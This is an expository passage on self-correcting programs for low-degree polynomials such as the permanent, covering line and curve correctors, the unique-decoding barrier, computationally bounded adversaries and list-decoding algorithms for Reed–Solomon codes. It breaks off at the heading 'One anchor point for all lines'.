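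In small fields, the line can be the better choice. For degree 60 over the field of size 101, the polynomial along the curve can have degree 120, and 100 values cannot determine it. The line corrector tolerates error rates up to 10%. For degree 10, both methods are guaranteed to tolerate a 20% error rate with 50 points and a majority vote. With more points, the curve has the higher guaranteed tolerance.

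Decoding also takes longer. For 10,000 points, plain Gaussian elimination takes on the order of 10¹² field operations per curve, so at this size one would use one of the faster decoders. If the program is slow, as expected for large permanents, running it may still take most of the total time.

The curve can also have a higher degree. With k random coefficients, any k points of the curve are independent, and the polynomial to decode has degree up to kd. The greater independence allows stronger inequalities than Chebyshev's. With 10,000 points, d = 10 and an error rate of 47.9%, the quadratic curve fails with probability at most 6.3%. A curve with four random coefficients lowers this bound to about 1.4%, using an inequality based on fourth powers. A vote among three quadratic curves achieves about the same, so the extra coefficients mainly reduce the number of program runs. But they also lower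 the threshold before slack, from 49.9% to 49.8% in this example and from 40% to 30% with only 100 points.

The program must still be a fixed function when the queries lie on a curve. Two points of a line reveal x, and although two points of the curve carry no information about it, three are enough to reveal it. A respondent who remembers c(1), c(2) and c(3) can compute x = 3c(1) − 3c(2) + c(3) and then work out the rest of the curve. So the respondent can answer the first three queries correctly and then follow a false polynomial on most of the others.

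### The 1991 and 1992 papers

The two correctors appeared about a year apart. Trevisan credits decoding along a line to *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991), by Gemmell, Lipton, Ronitt Rubinfeld, Sudan and Avi Wigderson. In *Papers*, his annotated publication list, Sudan describes it as an extended abstract, parts of which he and Rubinfeld published in full in 1996. *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials*, a six-page article in *Information Processing Letters*, presents the curve corrector.

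According to a later paper, *Learning Polynomials with Queries* by Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, the 1991 work raised the tolerated error rate from a value proportional to 1/d to almost 1/4, and the 1992 work raised it to almost 1/2. Both results assume that the degree is small compared with the field size. These rates match the limits of (1 − d/q)/4 and 1/2 − d/N − s as d/q approaches zero and the number of points grows.

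Complexity theorists now use the corrector as a standard tool. In *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, Ren and Williams (2026) prove that a certain class of exponential-time computations contains a function that needs circuits almost as large as the hardest functions do. Their proof encodes the record of a computation as a Reed–Muller string, and they quote a corrector for such strings as a known theorem, citing Gemmell and Sudan's article among their sources. This corrector tolerates an error rate of 1/4 and returns the right value on every input with probability at least 2/3, or with certainty if there are no errors.

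The line corrector cannot handle an error rate of 1/4, since at this success probability it only tolerates rates below 1/6. The curve corrector can, using only 69 points for degree 10 and little more than 4d points when the degree d is large. It need not read the whole curve, so the number of runs need not grow with the field. This fits the running time in Ren and Williams' theorem, which is polynomial in the degree, the number of variables and the logarithm of the field size. Their theorem assumes a field much larger than the square of the degree, which is more than the calculation with Chebyshev's inequality requires.

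## Why no corrector passes half the distance

No improvement to the curve corrector could make it work past half the distance, because at that error rate two different polynomials can fit the same program equally well, and no set of queries can determine which is right.

### Two polynomials and one program

Let P and Q be polynomials of degree at most d that disagree on exactly a fraction 1 − d/q of the inputs. In the running example, P can be the permanent and Q the permanent plus (x₁ − 1)(x₁ − 2)…(x₁ − 10), where x₁ is the top left entry of the matrix. Suppose a program returns the common value wherever P and Q agree, the value of P on half of the remaining inputs, and the value of Q on the other half. Its error rate is (1 − d/q)/2 whether the true function is P or Q, up to a difference of one input when the number of disagreements is odd.

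Suppose a corrector uses this program to find the value at an input x where P(x) and Q(x) differ. It has only the program's outputs and its own random draws, and neither depends on which polynomial is the true one. Its probability of returning P(x) is therefore the same whether P or Q is the true polynomial, and so is its probability of returning Q(x). These two probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. If it is the probability of returning P(x), the corrector fails when P is the true polynomial, and otherwise it fails when Q is.

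No corrector can therefore guarantee the right value at an error rate of

(1 − d/q)/2,

which is the unique-decoding barrier. For degree 10 over the field of size 101, it is 91/202, or about 45%.

The proof places no limit on the corrector's resources. A corrector could run the program on all 10²⁰⁰ inputs and compare the outputs with every polynomial of degree at most 10, and P and Q would still fit equally well. Repeating the procedure and taking a vote only makes the corrector return its most frequent value more consistently. The proof also applies separately to each input where P and Q differ, so for at least one of the two polynomials the corrector is unreliable on at least half of these inputs, or 45% of all inputs, which is as many as the program got wrong.

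When the program's error rate is below half the distance, the right polynomial is the only one that close to the program. If two different polynomials each differed from the program on less than half the distance, they would differ from each other on less than the full distance, which is impossible. Over the field of size 101, the curve corrector with a majority vote is guaranteed to work only up to an error rate of about 33%. Between 33% and 45%, the program's outputs still determine the right polynomial, so a better method might find it.

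The same argument works for any error-correcting code. Guruswami (2006), in *Algorithmic Results in List Decoding*, considers a code in which a fraction R of each string is information and the rest is redundancy. At least two strings in the code must agree on almost a fraction R of their positions, because there are more messages than ways to fill slightly fewer than that many positions. An adversary can then change a fraction (1 − R)/2 of either string to produce one halfway between them. Replacing polynomials with a better code would not help much either. According to Trevisan, the best possible limit for an alphabet of q symbols is essentially 1/2 − 1/(2q), which is 49.5% for 101 symbols, and polynomials of degree 1 already reach it.

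The proof assumes that the user knows nothing about the true function except its degree. Someone who knows that the function is the permanent can rule out Q by other means, such as Nisan's check against smaller matrices. The proof also assumes that the corrector returns a single value. A corrector that returned both P(x) and Q(x) would include the right value in either case, which is the idea behind list decoding.

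### Visible and silent failure

Past the barrier, the result depends on how the wrong values relate to one another. Suppose a program over the field of size 10,007 has an error rate of 60%, and the curve corrector uses 10,000 points. The polynomial along the curve has degree at most 20, so the decoder can correct up to 4,989 errors. It therefore searches for a polynomial that matches at least 5,011 of the 10,000 values.

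Suppose first that each wrong value is drawn independently at random. The true polynomial matches only about 4,000 values on a typical curve, too few for the decoder to accept it. Any other polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than 20 points, so it would have to match at least 4,991 of the 6,000 random values. By the bound of McEliece and Swanson, the probability that the decoder finds such a polynomial is below 1/4,989!, which is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. The corrector therefore reports failure repeatedly, and the user learns that the program is too faulty to correct.

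The risk of a false polynomial is negligible over the smaller field too. In *The undetected error probability for Reed-Solomon codes*, Cheung and McEliece derived an exact formula for the risk after a given number of random errors. They observed that the risk rapidly approaches its value for completely random data as the number of errors grows.

Coherent errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the program returns the determinant on 60% of all matrices and the permanent on the other 40%. The determinant is also a polynomial of degree 10, so it differs from the permanent on at least 99.9% of all matrices. The program therefore has an error rate of about 60% when computing the permanent, but at most 40% when computing the determinant, which is well within the corrector's tolerance.

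The corrector therefore returns the determinant. On a single curve, about 4,000 values disagree with the determinant, and the decoder can fail only if at least 4,990 do. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most 2,400/990², or about 0.25%, for every input matrix. If the corrector takes a vote among a few curves, it almost always returns the determinant, even on matrices where the program had returned the permanent. Correction thus raises the error rate for computing the permanent from 60% to at least 99.9%.

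The user gets no warning during the process. Almost every curve decodes successfully, and the number of discarded values is what the user would expect from a program that is right on 60% of all inputs. Simple spot checks may not reveal the problem either, because the determinant and the permanent are equal for triangular matrices, including the identity matrix. A user who knew that the program was wrong on 60% of all inputs could conclude that a polynomial matching 60% of its outputs is the wrong one, but measuring the error rate would require the right values for a random sample of inputs.

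The change from success to silent failure is abrupt. With a majority vote, the corrector returns the permanent on every input if the program returns the determinant on at most 49.1% of matrices. At 50.9% or more, the corrector returns the determinant on every input. If the program returns the determinant on exactly half of the matrices, chosen at random, and the permanent on the other half, about one curve in six produces a failure report, and the rest split evenly between the permanent and the determinant.

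The corrector can fail silently only if a single wrong polynomial accounts for about half of the program's outputs or more. The total number of errors matters less. The corrector reports a failure when the program returns unrelated wrong values on 90% of inputs, but fails silently when the program returns the determinant on 51%. It also reports a failure if 45% of the outputs match the determinant, 40% match the permanent and the other 15% are random, because neither polynomial matches enough outputs to be recovered.

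Over a small field, failure reports on some curves can warn the user of a silent failure. Suppose a program over the field of size 101 adds 1 to the permanent on a random 60% of the matrices. On a curve of 100 points, an average of 40 values disagree with the false polynomial, but the decoder tolerates at most 39. About 46% of the curves decode to the permanent plus 1, and nearly all the others produce failure reports. A user who excludes the failed curves from the vote still gets the wrong value every time.

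### When the wrong values are random

In the barrier proof, all of the program's wrong values follow one polynomial, but when errors are unrelated, correction is possible far beyond half the distance.

Rudra and Uurtamo (2010), in *Two Theorems in List Decoding*, study errors whose positions are chosen by an adversary but whose values are random. They show that, for any small margin ε and any code with a large enough alphabet, the original string is very likely the only string of the code in range as long as the share of errors is at least ε below the distance, so random values double the limit. The alphabet size must grow exponentially with 1/ε. For Reed–Solomon codes, the distance is a hard limit, because any larger number of errors leaves at least one other string of the code in range.

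In the running example, a line over the field of size 10,007 has 10,006 points besides the input. Suppose the program is wrong on 99% of them, with random wrong values, so that only 100 values are right. Another polynomial of degree 10 could match at most ten of these, so it would need at least 90 matches among the random values to fit as well as the right one. Adding up the probabilities over all polynomials and all sets of 90 points gives less than 10⁻⁹⁴, so the right polynomial is almost certainly the only one that matches 1% of the line.

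For low degrees and moderate error rates, testing random sets of points is enough to find this polynomial. For degree 10 and an error rate of 60%, about one set of eleven points in 24,000 contains only right values, and the polynomial through it is easy to recognise because it matches the program on 40% of the line. This search would recover the 10 by 10 permanent from any program with 60% unrelated errors, although that rate is above the barrier. For degree 100 at the same error rate, it would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts.

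Finding the right polynomial can be hard even when it is unique. Rudra and Uurtamo point out that the security of a cryptosystem by Kiayias and Yung depends on this difficulty. They give a faster algorithm for decoding Reed–Solomon codes with very many random errors, but it still takes exponential time, which is too slow to break the system.

### Random positions in a field of two elements

Over the field with two elements, every wrong value is the opposite of the right one, so only the positions of the errors can be random. Two different polynomials of degree at most r in m variables can differ on as little as a 2⁻ʳ fraction of the inputs. For example, the product x₁x₂…xᵣ differs from the zero polynomial only where x₁, …, xᵣ all equal 1. The barrier is half of 2⁻ʳ, which is 12.5% for degree 2 and about 0.05% for degree 10.

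Many more errors can be corrected if their positions are random. Saptharishi, Shpilka and Volk (2015) give an algorithm in *Efficiently decoding Reed-Muller codes from random errors* that corrects errors in almost half of all values if the degree grows more slowly than √m. It recovers the polynomial with high probability over the positions of the errors, and takes about n⁴ steps, where n = 2ᵐ is the number of inputs. An adversary could prevent recovery at a degree of about √m by changing only slightly more than a 2^(−√m) fraction of the values.

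The algorithm resembles Berlekamp–Welch decoding. Let y be the damaged table of values. The algorithm finds all polynomials E of degree at most (m − r)/2 for which y · E is a polynomial of degree at most (m + r)/2, again by solving a system of linear equations. With many variables over a tiny field, a single solution is no longer enough, so the algorithm takes the points where all the solutions are zero. These are exactly the errors, provided that a polynomial of degree (m + r)/2 could be recovered if its values at those points were missing.

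This condition explains why the limit is one half. When r is small compared with √m, polynomials of degree (m + r)/2 have about n/2 coefficients, so recovering one takes at least about half of its values. Two groups showed in 2015 that slightly more than half of the values are enough for almost every choice of the missing positions.

The gain is also large at the other extreme, where the degree is close to the number of variables. *Reed-Muller codes for random erasures and errors* (2014) proved that codes of such high degree can correct many more random errors than their distance guarantees, though it gave no efficient algorithm. For example, two polynomials of degree 92 in 100 variables may differ on only 256 inputs, so 128 errors in the worst places are enough to prevent unique recovery. If the errors are in random places instead, the bound that Saptharishi and colleagues use allows at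 least 73,000 of them to be corrected with 99% probability.

Later work covers the degrees in between, using a decoder that picks the closest polynomial however long the search takes. *On the Performance of Reed-Muller Codes with respect to Random Errors* (2018) shows that this decoder can correct errors in almost half of all values for degrees up to nearly m/2. The survey *Reed-Muller Codes* (2020) gives the gap between these degrees and m/2 as order √(m log m).

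The natural yardstick for random errors is Shannon's capacity, the highest share of information at which any code allows reliable recovery. If each value flips independently with probability p, the capacity is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is about one half for p = 11%. The 2018 paper proved that Reed–Muller codes reach capacity for degrees up to m/70. *A proof that Reed-Muller codes achieve Shannon capacity on symmetric channels* (2023) extended this to codes with any fixed share of information below capacity. A code in which slightly less than half of the string is information can thus recover from 11% random errors, although its degree is about m/2 and its worst-case barrier is only about 2^(−m/2). The probability of failure shrinks extremely fast, as 2^(−2^(c√m)) for some constant c. *Reed–Muller Codes Achieve the Symmetric Capacity on Finite-State Channels* (2026) extends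 the result to noise with memory, for which errors may come in bursts.

These decoders read the whole table of values, so they are not self-correctors. Random error positions would also not help in the determinant example, where the 60% of matrices with wrong values could be chosen at random. Over a large field, two low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, so errors at random positions can still match the second polynomial. Over the field with two elements, low-degree polynomials can agree on most inputs, so random errors also fall where the two agree, and there they match neither polynomial.

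### An adversary with limited computing power

In 1994, Richard Lipton proposed another way past the barrier, which is to limit the adversary's computing power. The adversary may still choose the errors maliciously, up to a given error rate, but must do so in time polynomial in the length of the string. At first, this helped only when the sender and receiver shared a secret key. They can use the key to scramble the string so that the adversary's errors look random to the receiver, and random errors are easier to correct.

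In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues removed the need for a shared secret by using digital signatures. The sender signs with a secret key, and everyone, including the adversary, knows the public key for checking signatures.

1. The sender adds a counter to the message and signs both.
2. The sender encodes the message, the counter and the signature together as one string.
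3. The receiver computes a list of all candidates within the given error rate.
4. The receiver discards every candidate without a valid signature and picks the one with the highest counter.

The adversary may be able to put false candidates on the list, but making the receiver accept a new message would require forging a signature, which no efficient adversary can do. Signatures on old messages remain valid, so the adversary might steer the damaged string towards one of those messages. The counter solves this problem. Encoding the signature separately would not help, since the adversary could concentrate the errors on it.

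For Reed–Solomon codes, the method gives a unique answer up to an error rate of 1 − √R, where R is the share of the codeword that carries information. With R = 1/9, this limit is two thirds, compared with the usual four ninths. The method uses list decoding as a replaceable component, so any better list decoder would raise the limit without other changes to the method.

Micali and colleagues also prove that the sender needs a secret. An adversary who knows everything the sender knows can encode a second message the same way, then deliver a string that matches the encoding of the real message on half of the positions and the encoding of the second on the other half. The receiver cannot tell which message came from the sender, and picks the wrong one with probability at least 1/2. This is the same argument as the one with P and Q, and it works at any error rate above one half, for any alphabet.

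Later schemes relax other conditions but keep an encoder that prepares the data. In *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2016), the encoder adds its own random bits. The scheme in *Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world* needs no secret keys, only public random bits and a strong cryptographic hash function, so its error rate cannot exceed one half. The scheme closest to self-correction, in *Computationally Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes, Revisited* (2023), has a decoder that reads only a small part of the string, but its encoder still signs the data.

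A self-corrector has no such encoder. The permanent of every matrix is fixed, so nobody can attach a signature to it before the program introduces errors. In a message code, a false candidate can be rejected because it lacks a valid signature. Here, the permanent plus 1 is also a polynomial of degree at most 10, so the degree bound does not distinguish it from the permanent. A program that can compute the permanent can return it whenever the top left entry is at most 50, and add 1 otherwise. Over the field of size 101, its outputs then match the permanent on 51 of every 101 matrices and the permanent plus 1 on the other 50. Limiting the program's computing power does not prevent this, since the attack adds only one comparison and one addition.

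## List decoding on a single line

List decoding returns every polynomial of the allowed degree that agrees with the data on at least a stated fraction of the points. For example, if a program returns the permanent on half of all matrices and the permanent plus 1 on the other half, list decoding returns both polynomials. Peter Elias and John Wozencraft independently proposed the idea in the late 1950s, but the first efficient algorithm for polynomials appeared in 1997.

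On a single line, the data are n pairs (x, y), as in Berlekamp–Welch decoding, and the candidates are polynomials in one variable of degree at most d. A match is a point where a candidate agrees with the data. For 100 points and degree 10, unique decoding requires 56 matches, while list decoding can work with 32.

### Why there are few candidates

Two different candidates of degree at most 10 can share at most 10 matches. Three candidates with at least 45 matches each would cover at least 3·45 − 3·10 = 105 points, but there are only 100, so at most two candidates can have 45 or more matches.

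The same inclusion–exclusion argument works in general. Suppose each candidate has agreement a, and a is greater than √(2d/n). If there were 2/a candidates or more, one could pick k of them, where k is 2/a rounded up. Adding up their matches and subtracting all pairwise overlaps gives a lower bound on the fraction of points they cover:

ka − (k(k − 1)/2) · d/n.

Since k − 1 is less than 2/a and d/n is less than a²/2, the subtracted term is less than ka/2. The candidates would therefore cover more than a fraction ka/2 of the points, and ka/2 is at least 1. This is impossible, so there are fewer than 2/a candidates.

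The proof uses only the bound on how often two candidates agree, so it also works for polynomials in many variables on the whole input space, with q in place of n. For degree 10 over the field of size 10,007, the threshold √(2d/q) is about 4.5%. A program that is right on 10% of all inputs is above this threshold, so fewer than 20 such polynomials agree with it on at least 10% of inputs.

Counting pairs of candidates gives a better threshold, as Kumar and Ron-Zewi (2026), in *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes*, show in a short proof. Suppose L candidates have s matches each. On average, Ls/n candidates match the data at a given point, and any two that match there also agree with each other. The total number of such agreements is smallest when the matches are spread evenly over the points, but it cannot exceed d for each pair of candidates. Comparing the two bounds gives

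L ≤ n(s − d)/(s² − nd), provided that s² > nd.

This is the Johnson bound. The list stays short as long as every candidate has more than √(nd) matches. For 100 points and degree 10, there are at most 5 candidates with 40 matches, 11 with 35 and 91 with 32. With 31 matches, s² is less than nd and the formula gives no limit. The bound applies to every error-correcting code. If any two strings of a code differ on at least a fraction δ of positions, lists stay short up to an error rate of 1 − √(1 − δ), which is always more than half the distance. Here δ is 90%, so the limit is about 68%, while half the distance is 45%.

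An adversary can always force the list to have more than one entry by picking several polynomials that agree on the same ten points and dividing the other 90 points among them. Two polynomials then get 55 matches each, three get 40, and four get at least 32. A decoder that returns at most L candidates therefore cannot tolerate an error rate of L/(L + 1) times the distance. This limit is the generalised Singleton bound, and for L = 1 it is the unique-decoding barrier.

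### Sudan's algorithm

The Johnson bound limits the number of candidates but does not help to find them. Berlekamp–Welch decoding looks for an equation N(x) − y · E(x) = 0 that holds at every data point. With so many errors, there may be no such equation of low enough degree. Sudan, in *Ideal Error-correcting codes*, gives the example of a channel that transmits each value p(x) either correctly or multiplied by a fixed constant ω, with equal probability. Every data point then satisfies

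(y − p(x)) · (y − ω · p(x)) = 0,

which is a simple equation, but it contains y². The program that sometimes adds 1 to the permanent has a similar equation, with p(x) + 1 in place of ω · p(x).

Madhu Sudan's 1997 algorithm therefore allows higher powers of y. It assigns the term xⁱyʲ the weight i + dj, because this is the largest degree the term can have when y is a polynomial of degree d in x. Given a weight limit D, the algorithm works as follows.

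1. Find a polynomial Q(x, y), not identically zero, that is zero at all n data points and has no term of weight above D.
2. Factor Q.
3. For each factor of the form y − p(x), return p if its degree is at most d and it has more than D matches.

Step 1 is a system of n linear equations in the coefficients of Q, which has a non-zero solution whenever there are more coefficients than equations. For 100 points and degree 10, D = 40 is enough, because Q then has 105 possible terms: 41 without y, 31 with y, 21 with y², 11 with y³ and one with y⁴.

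Let p be any polynomial of degree at most 10 with at least 41 matches. Then Q(x, p(x)) is a polynomial in x of degree at most 40. It is zero at every match, since p(x) = y and Q(x, y) = 0 there. It therefore has more roots than its degree allows, so it is identically zero. Q(x, p(x)) is also the remainder when Q is divided by y − p(x) as a polynomial in y, so y − p(x) divides Q. The algorithm therefore finds every polynomial of degree at most 10 with at least 41 matches, and there are at most four of them because Q has degree at most 4 in y.

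In general, the number of terms of weight at most D is greater than D²/(2d), so the algorithm finds every polynomial with more than √(2nd) matches. For 100 points and degree 10, this bound requires 45 matches, so it allows 55 errors. Counting the terms exactly, as above, raises the number of allowed errors to 59. Step 2 relies on efficient methods for factoring polynomials in two variables, which several researchers developed in the 1980s.

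### Two lines through five points

The worked example for Berlekamp–Welch decoding used the line 2x + 3 over the field of size 7, with wrong values at x = 1 and x = 4. Suppose the value at x = 0 is now missing. The remaining values are 0, 0, 2, 1, 6 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Berlekamp–Welch decoding can correct only one error with five points, and there are two.

For D = 2, the polynomial Q has six coefficients, for 1, x, x², y, xy and y². The five data points give five equations, whose only solution, up to a constant factor, is

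Q = y² + 2y + 3x² + 5x + 6.

One can factor this by completing the square. In the field of size 7, Q equals (y + 1)² − (2x + 4)², so

Q = (y − (2x + 3)) · (y − (5x + 2)).

The line 2x + 3 matches the data at x = 2, 3 and 5, and the line 5x + 2 matches at x = 1, 4 and 5. Each has three matches and two errors, so both fit equally well and both belong on the list. No third line can have three matches, since it would have to be another factor of Q.

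### What multiplicities add

*Improved Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Algebraic-Geometry Codes*, by Guruswami and Sudan (1999), lowers the requirement from √(2nd) matches to √(nd), which is the Johnson bound. Their algorithm requires the curve Q(x, y) = 0 to pass through each data point several times. A curve that crosses itself at a point, for instance, passes through it twice. Requiring two passes takes three equations per point instead of one, but each match then counts as a double root of Q(x, p(x)), so half as many matches give the same number of roots.

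Q meets the condition for a general multiplicity m at a data point (x₁, y₁) if Q(x₁ + T, y₁ + U), expanded as a polynomial in T and U, has no terms of total degree less than m. There are m(m + 1)/2 possible terms of this kind, and setting the coefficient of each to zero gives one linear equation for the coefficients of Q. If p(x₁) = y₁, then p(x₁ + T) − y₁ is divisible by T. Substituting this difference for U therefore leaves only terms divisible by Tᵐ, so Q(x, p(x)) has a root of multiplicity at least m at x₁.

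A candidate with s matches now gives ms roots, counted with multiplicity, so the algorithm finds it if ms is greater than D. There are n · m(m + 1)/2 equations and more than D²/(2d) coefficients. A non-zero Q therefore exists if D is √(nd · m(m + 1)), rounded down. Dividing by m gives the requirement

s > √(nd(1 + 1/m)).

For m = 1, this is Sudan's bound of √(2nd), and it approaches √(nd) as m grows. The table shows the exact values for 100 points and degree 10. Berlekamp–Welch decoding corrects 44 errors with the same parameters.

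| Multiplicity | Equations | Matches required | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| 2 | 300 | 37 | 63 |
| 3 | 600 | 35 | 65 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 34 | 66 |
| 8 | 3,600 | 33 | 67 |
| 29 | 43,500 | 32 | 68 |

Most of the gain comes from small multiplicities, and correcting the last error takes by far the most computation. Plain Gaussian elimination on 43,500 equations takes on the order of 10¹⁴ field operations, compared with a million for Berlekamp–Welch. Kumar and Ron-Zewi describe much faster methods whose running time grows only slightly faster than n. No multiplicity allows a 69th error, because 31² is less than 1,000.

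Multiplicities also help at higher degrees, where Sudan's original algorithm does not improve on Berlekamp–Welch. For 100 points and degree 50, both correct 24 errors, while the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm corrects 29. Multiplicities can also differ between points, so a user can give more weight to the values they trust more.

Given values at 10,006 points on a line over the field of size 10,007, Guruswami and Sudan's algorithm can recover a polynomial of degree 10 that matches the values at 317 points, or 3.2% of them. It therefore tolerates 9,689 errors, compared with 4,997 for unique decoding.

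### Between the Johnson bound and capacity

List decoding cannot work with arbitrarily few matches. Any 11 of the 100 points determine a polynomial of degree at most 10, so a list of all polynomials with 11 matches could have trillions of entries. For large n, lists can grow exponentially once the required agreement falls below d/n. The corresponding error rate, 1 − d/n, is called list-decoding capacity. In the example, the Johnson bound does not settle whether the list stays short between 12 and 31 matches.

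For almost three decades, no efficient algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes went substantially beyond the Johnson bound. Researchers reached capacity with modified codes, in which each symbol contains several values of the polynomial or its derivatives. They also proved that ordinary Reed–Solomon codes have short lists up to capacity if the x's are a random subset of the field. *Deterministic Constructions of Reed–Solomon Codes Beyond the Johnson Bound* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces this work. The first proof to reach capacity required a field exponentially large in n, and later proofs reduced the size to about n² and then to a constant multiple of n. For agreement ε above capacity, the list has on the order of 1/ε entries. These proofs bound the length of the list but give no efficient way to compute it.

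In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (September 2026), Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for prime fields that works for every choice of x's. For any fixed ratio of degree to length and any fixed margin below capacity, the list size and running time are polynomial in the field size. The work started from an entry to the Proximity Prize, a crowd-sourced competition started by the Ethereum Foundation. The entry proved a list-size bound for one code with 262,144 points, at about ten errors beyond the Johnson bound. Brakensiek and colleagues developed the general result with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and state that they verified the proofs themselves.

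### Hidden derivatives

The new algorithm adds variables for the derivatives of p to Q, even though the decoder does not know their values. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, explain it with a single derivative p′. If p(x₁) = y₁, then a Taylor expansion back from x₁ + T to x₁ gives

p(x₁ + T) = y₁ + T · p′(x₁ + T) + E,

where E is divisible by T².

Guruswami and Sudan's conditions use only the fact that p(x₁ + T) − y₁ is divisible by T. The new polynomial Q(x, y, z) has a variable z for the derivative, and one substitutes y₁ + Tz + E for y. Each factor of E now contributes two factors of T, so fewer terms have to be set to zero, about m²/4 instead of m²/2 for each power of z. The resulting requirement is

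s > dB + √((nd/2)(1 + 1/B)),

where B times m is the limit on the power of z. If d is very small compared with n, the number of matches required approaches √(nd/2), which is below the Johnson bound. For 10,006 points and degree 10, the best choice is B = 3, which requires about 290 matches instead of 317. For 100 points, the formula gives 42 at best, so Guruswami and Sudan's 32 remains the better result.

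Each candidate p satisfies the differential equation Q(x, p(x), p′(x)) = 0, and an earlier algorithm by Swastik Kopparty finds the solutions. The field size is a power of a prime, called the characteristic, and the algorithm requires this prime to be greater than the degree of p. Using more derivatives lowers the required number of matches to (1 + ε)(d + 1) for any fixed ε > 0, but the number of derivatives grows quickly as ε shrinks. The formula of Harsha and colleagues requires about three million derivatives to list every polynomial of degree 10 with 22 matches among 100 points.

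### Where lists become long

The restriction to large characteristic is necessary in general. A field with 16 elements is a four-dimensional vector space over the field with two elements, and it has 15 subspaces with eight elements each. For each of these subspaces, the polynomial whose roots are its eight elements has the form

x⁸ + c₂x⁴ + c₁x² + c₀x.

This polynomial is zero on the subspace, so x⁸ agrees there with a polynomial of degree at most 4. So if the data are the values of x⁸, 15 different polynomials of degree at most 4 each match them at eight points. Eight matches is exactly the Johnson threshold, since √(16 · 4) = 8. The same construction gives 255 polynomials over the field with 256 elements, and the number keeps growing with the field.

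*Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) extends this approach to show that lists can grow faster than any power of n just past the Johnson bound. The result holds for codes that use every element of certain fields of small characteristic, at particular ratios of degree to field size, such as 1/4 for characteristic 2 and 1/9 or 4/9 for characteristic 3. Whether the same happens at every ratio is open. An earlier construction by Ben-Sasson, Kopparty and Radhakrishnan gave such long lists only when this ratio tends to zero.

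In prime fields, lists remain polynomial in length at any fixed margin below capacity, but their length need not be constant, contrary to a recent conjecture. Alrabiah and colleagues found a counterexample, which can be illustrated in the field of size 11. In that field, x⁵ is 1 on the non-zero squares and −1 on the other non-zero elements, and eleven different polynomials of degree at most 3 each agree with it on five elements. For infinitely many primes p, the same construction gives at least p polynomials of degree about p/3 that match the data on almost half of the points. This level of agreement is below the Johnson threshold of 58% but far above the 33% of capacity. Other constructions give lists as long as any chosen power of n.

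Choosing the x's carefully can avoid long lists even in fields of small characteristic. Chatterjee and colleagues give a method that goes beyond the Johnson bound but requires an extremely large field. They also describe an independent construction by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami that reaches capacity with list size of optimal order, uses a field of polynomial size and has an efficient decoder.

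### Proximity gaps

A related conjecture concerns two tables of values, u and v, and their combinations u + ζv, where ζ is an element of the field. Some cryptographic proof systems test whether both tables are close to low-degree polynomials by checking a single random combination. This is safe if the code has a proximity gap, meaning that if u + ζv agrees with a low-degree polynomial on a large set of points for more than a few values of ζ, then u and v must each agree with such a polynomial on a common set that is just as large. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved this for agreement above the Johnson threshold, and the question was whether it holds up to capacity.

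*Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) shows that, for a family of codes over prime fields, proximity gaps fail at a distance from capacity proportional to 1/log n. This distance shrinks as n grows, so the result does not rule out proximity gaps at a fixed distance from capacity. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) proves that proximity gaps do hold at a fixed distance, for every prime field and every choice of x's. The number of exceptional values of ζ is at most polynomial in n, with an exponent that depends on the distance, so the field must be much larger than n for a random ζ to be likely to avoid them.

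### Low degrees and large fields

A self-corrector that reads a whole line uses every non-zero element of the field, so the results for random or specially chosen x's do not apply to it directly. A corrector over a much larger field, however, could read only a suitable subset of the line. Jeronimo's list-decoding theorem is a closer fit because it covers all prime fields with at least n elements and degrees down to zero, with a list length that does not depend on the field size.

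But the theorem adds little when the degree is small. For any fixed margin γ, it lets us find polynomials with agreement of about d/n + γ. Once d/n is below γ², the Johnson threshold √(d/n) is lower than γ, so Guruswami and Sudan's algorithm already finds the same polynomials. For degree 10 over the field of size 10,007, their algorithm tolerates an error rate of 96.8%, while capacity is 99.9%.

The new results could help with a program that is right on 1% of inputs, a rate between these two limits. But for 1% agreement on a line, the formula of Harsha and colleagues requires more than 800 derivatives, and a polynomial of degree 10 has only ten that are not identically zero. An equation involving only higher derivatives can hold for every polynomial of degree 10, so it does not narrow down the candidates. With a single derivative, the required agreement falls from 3.2% to about 2.9%.

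For the permanent over a large prime field, the 1999 algorithm therefore already gives most of the possible benefit on each line. Each polynomial h on its list gives a candidate value h(0) for the input. A second random line through the same input gives another list, and the true value should appear on both lists if the program is correct at enough points on each line. But a false polynomial that fits the program well can also add a value to every list, so comparing lists does not always identify the right value.

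## Turning a very noisy solver into a short list of programs

Local list correction turns a program that is right on only a small fraction of inputs into a short list of programs, one of which computes the true function on every input. List decoding finds every polynomial that fits the program well on a single line. The remaining problem is to match the entries from different lines that belong to the same polynomial.

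### Lists that do not match up

Suppose a program over the field of size 10,007 returns the permanent on a random half of all 10 by 10 matrices and the determinant on the rest. To find the permanent of a matrix x, the user draws a random line through x and list-decodes the program's outputs on it. The list contains one polynomial for the permanent and one for the determinant, which gives two candidate values at x. A second matrix gives two more. The decoder returns the entries in an arbitrary order, so the user cannot tell which value at the first matrix goes with which value at the second. For 100 matrices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one value from each list, and the user wants the one with only permanents.

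A program that always returned the first entry on its list would mix the two functions again and be no better than the original. The corrector needs a way to recognise the same polynomial on different lines.

### One anchor point for all lines

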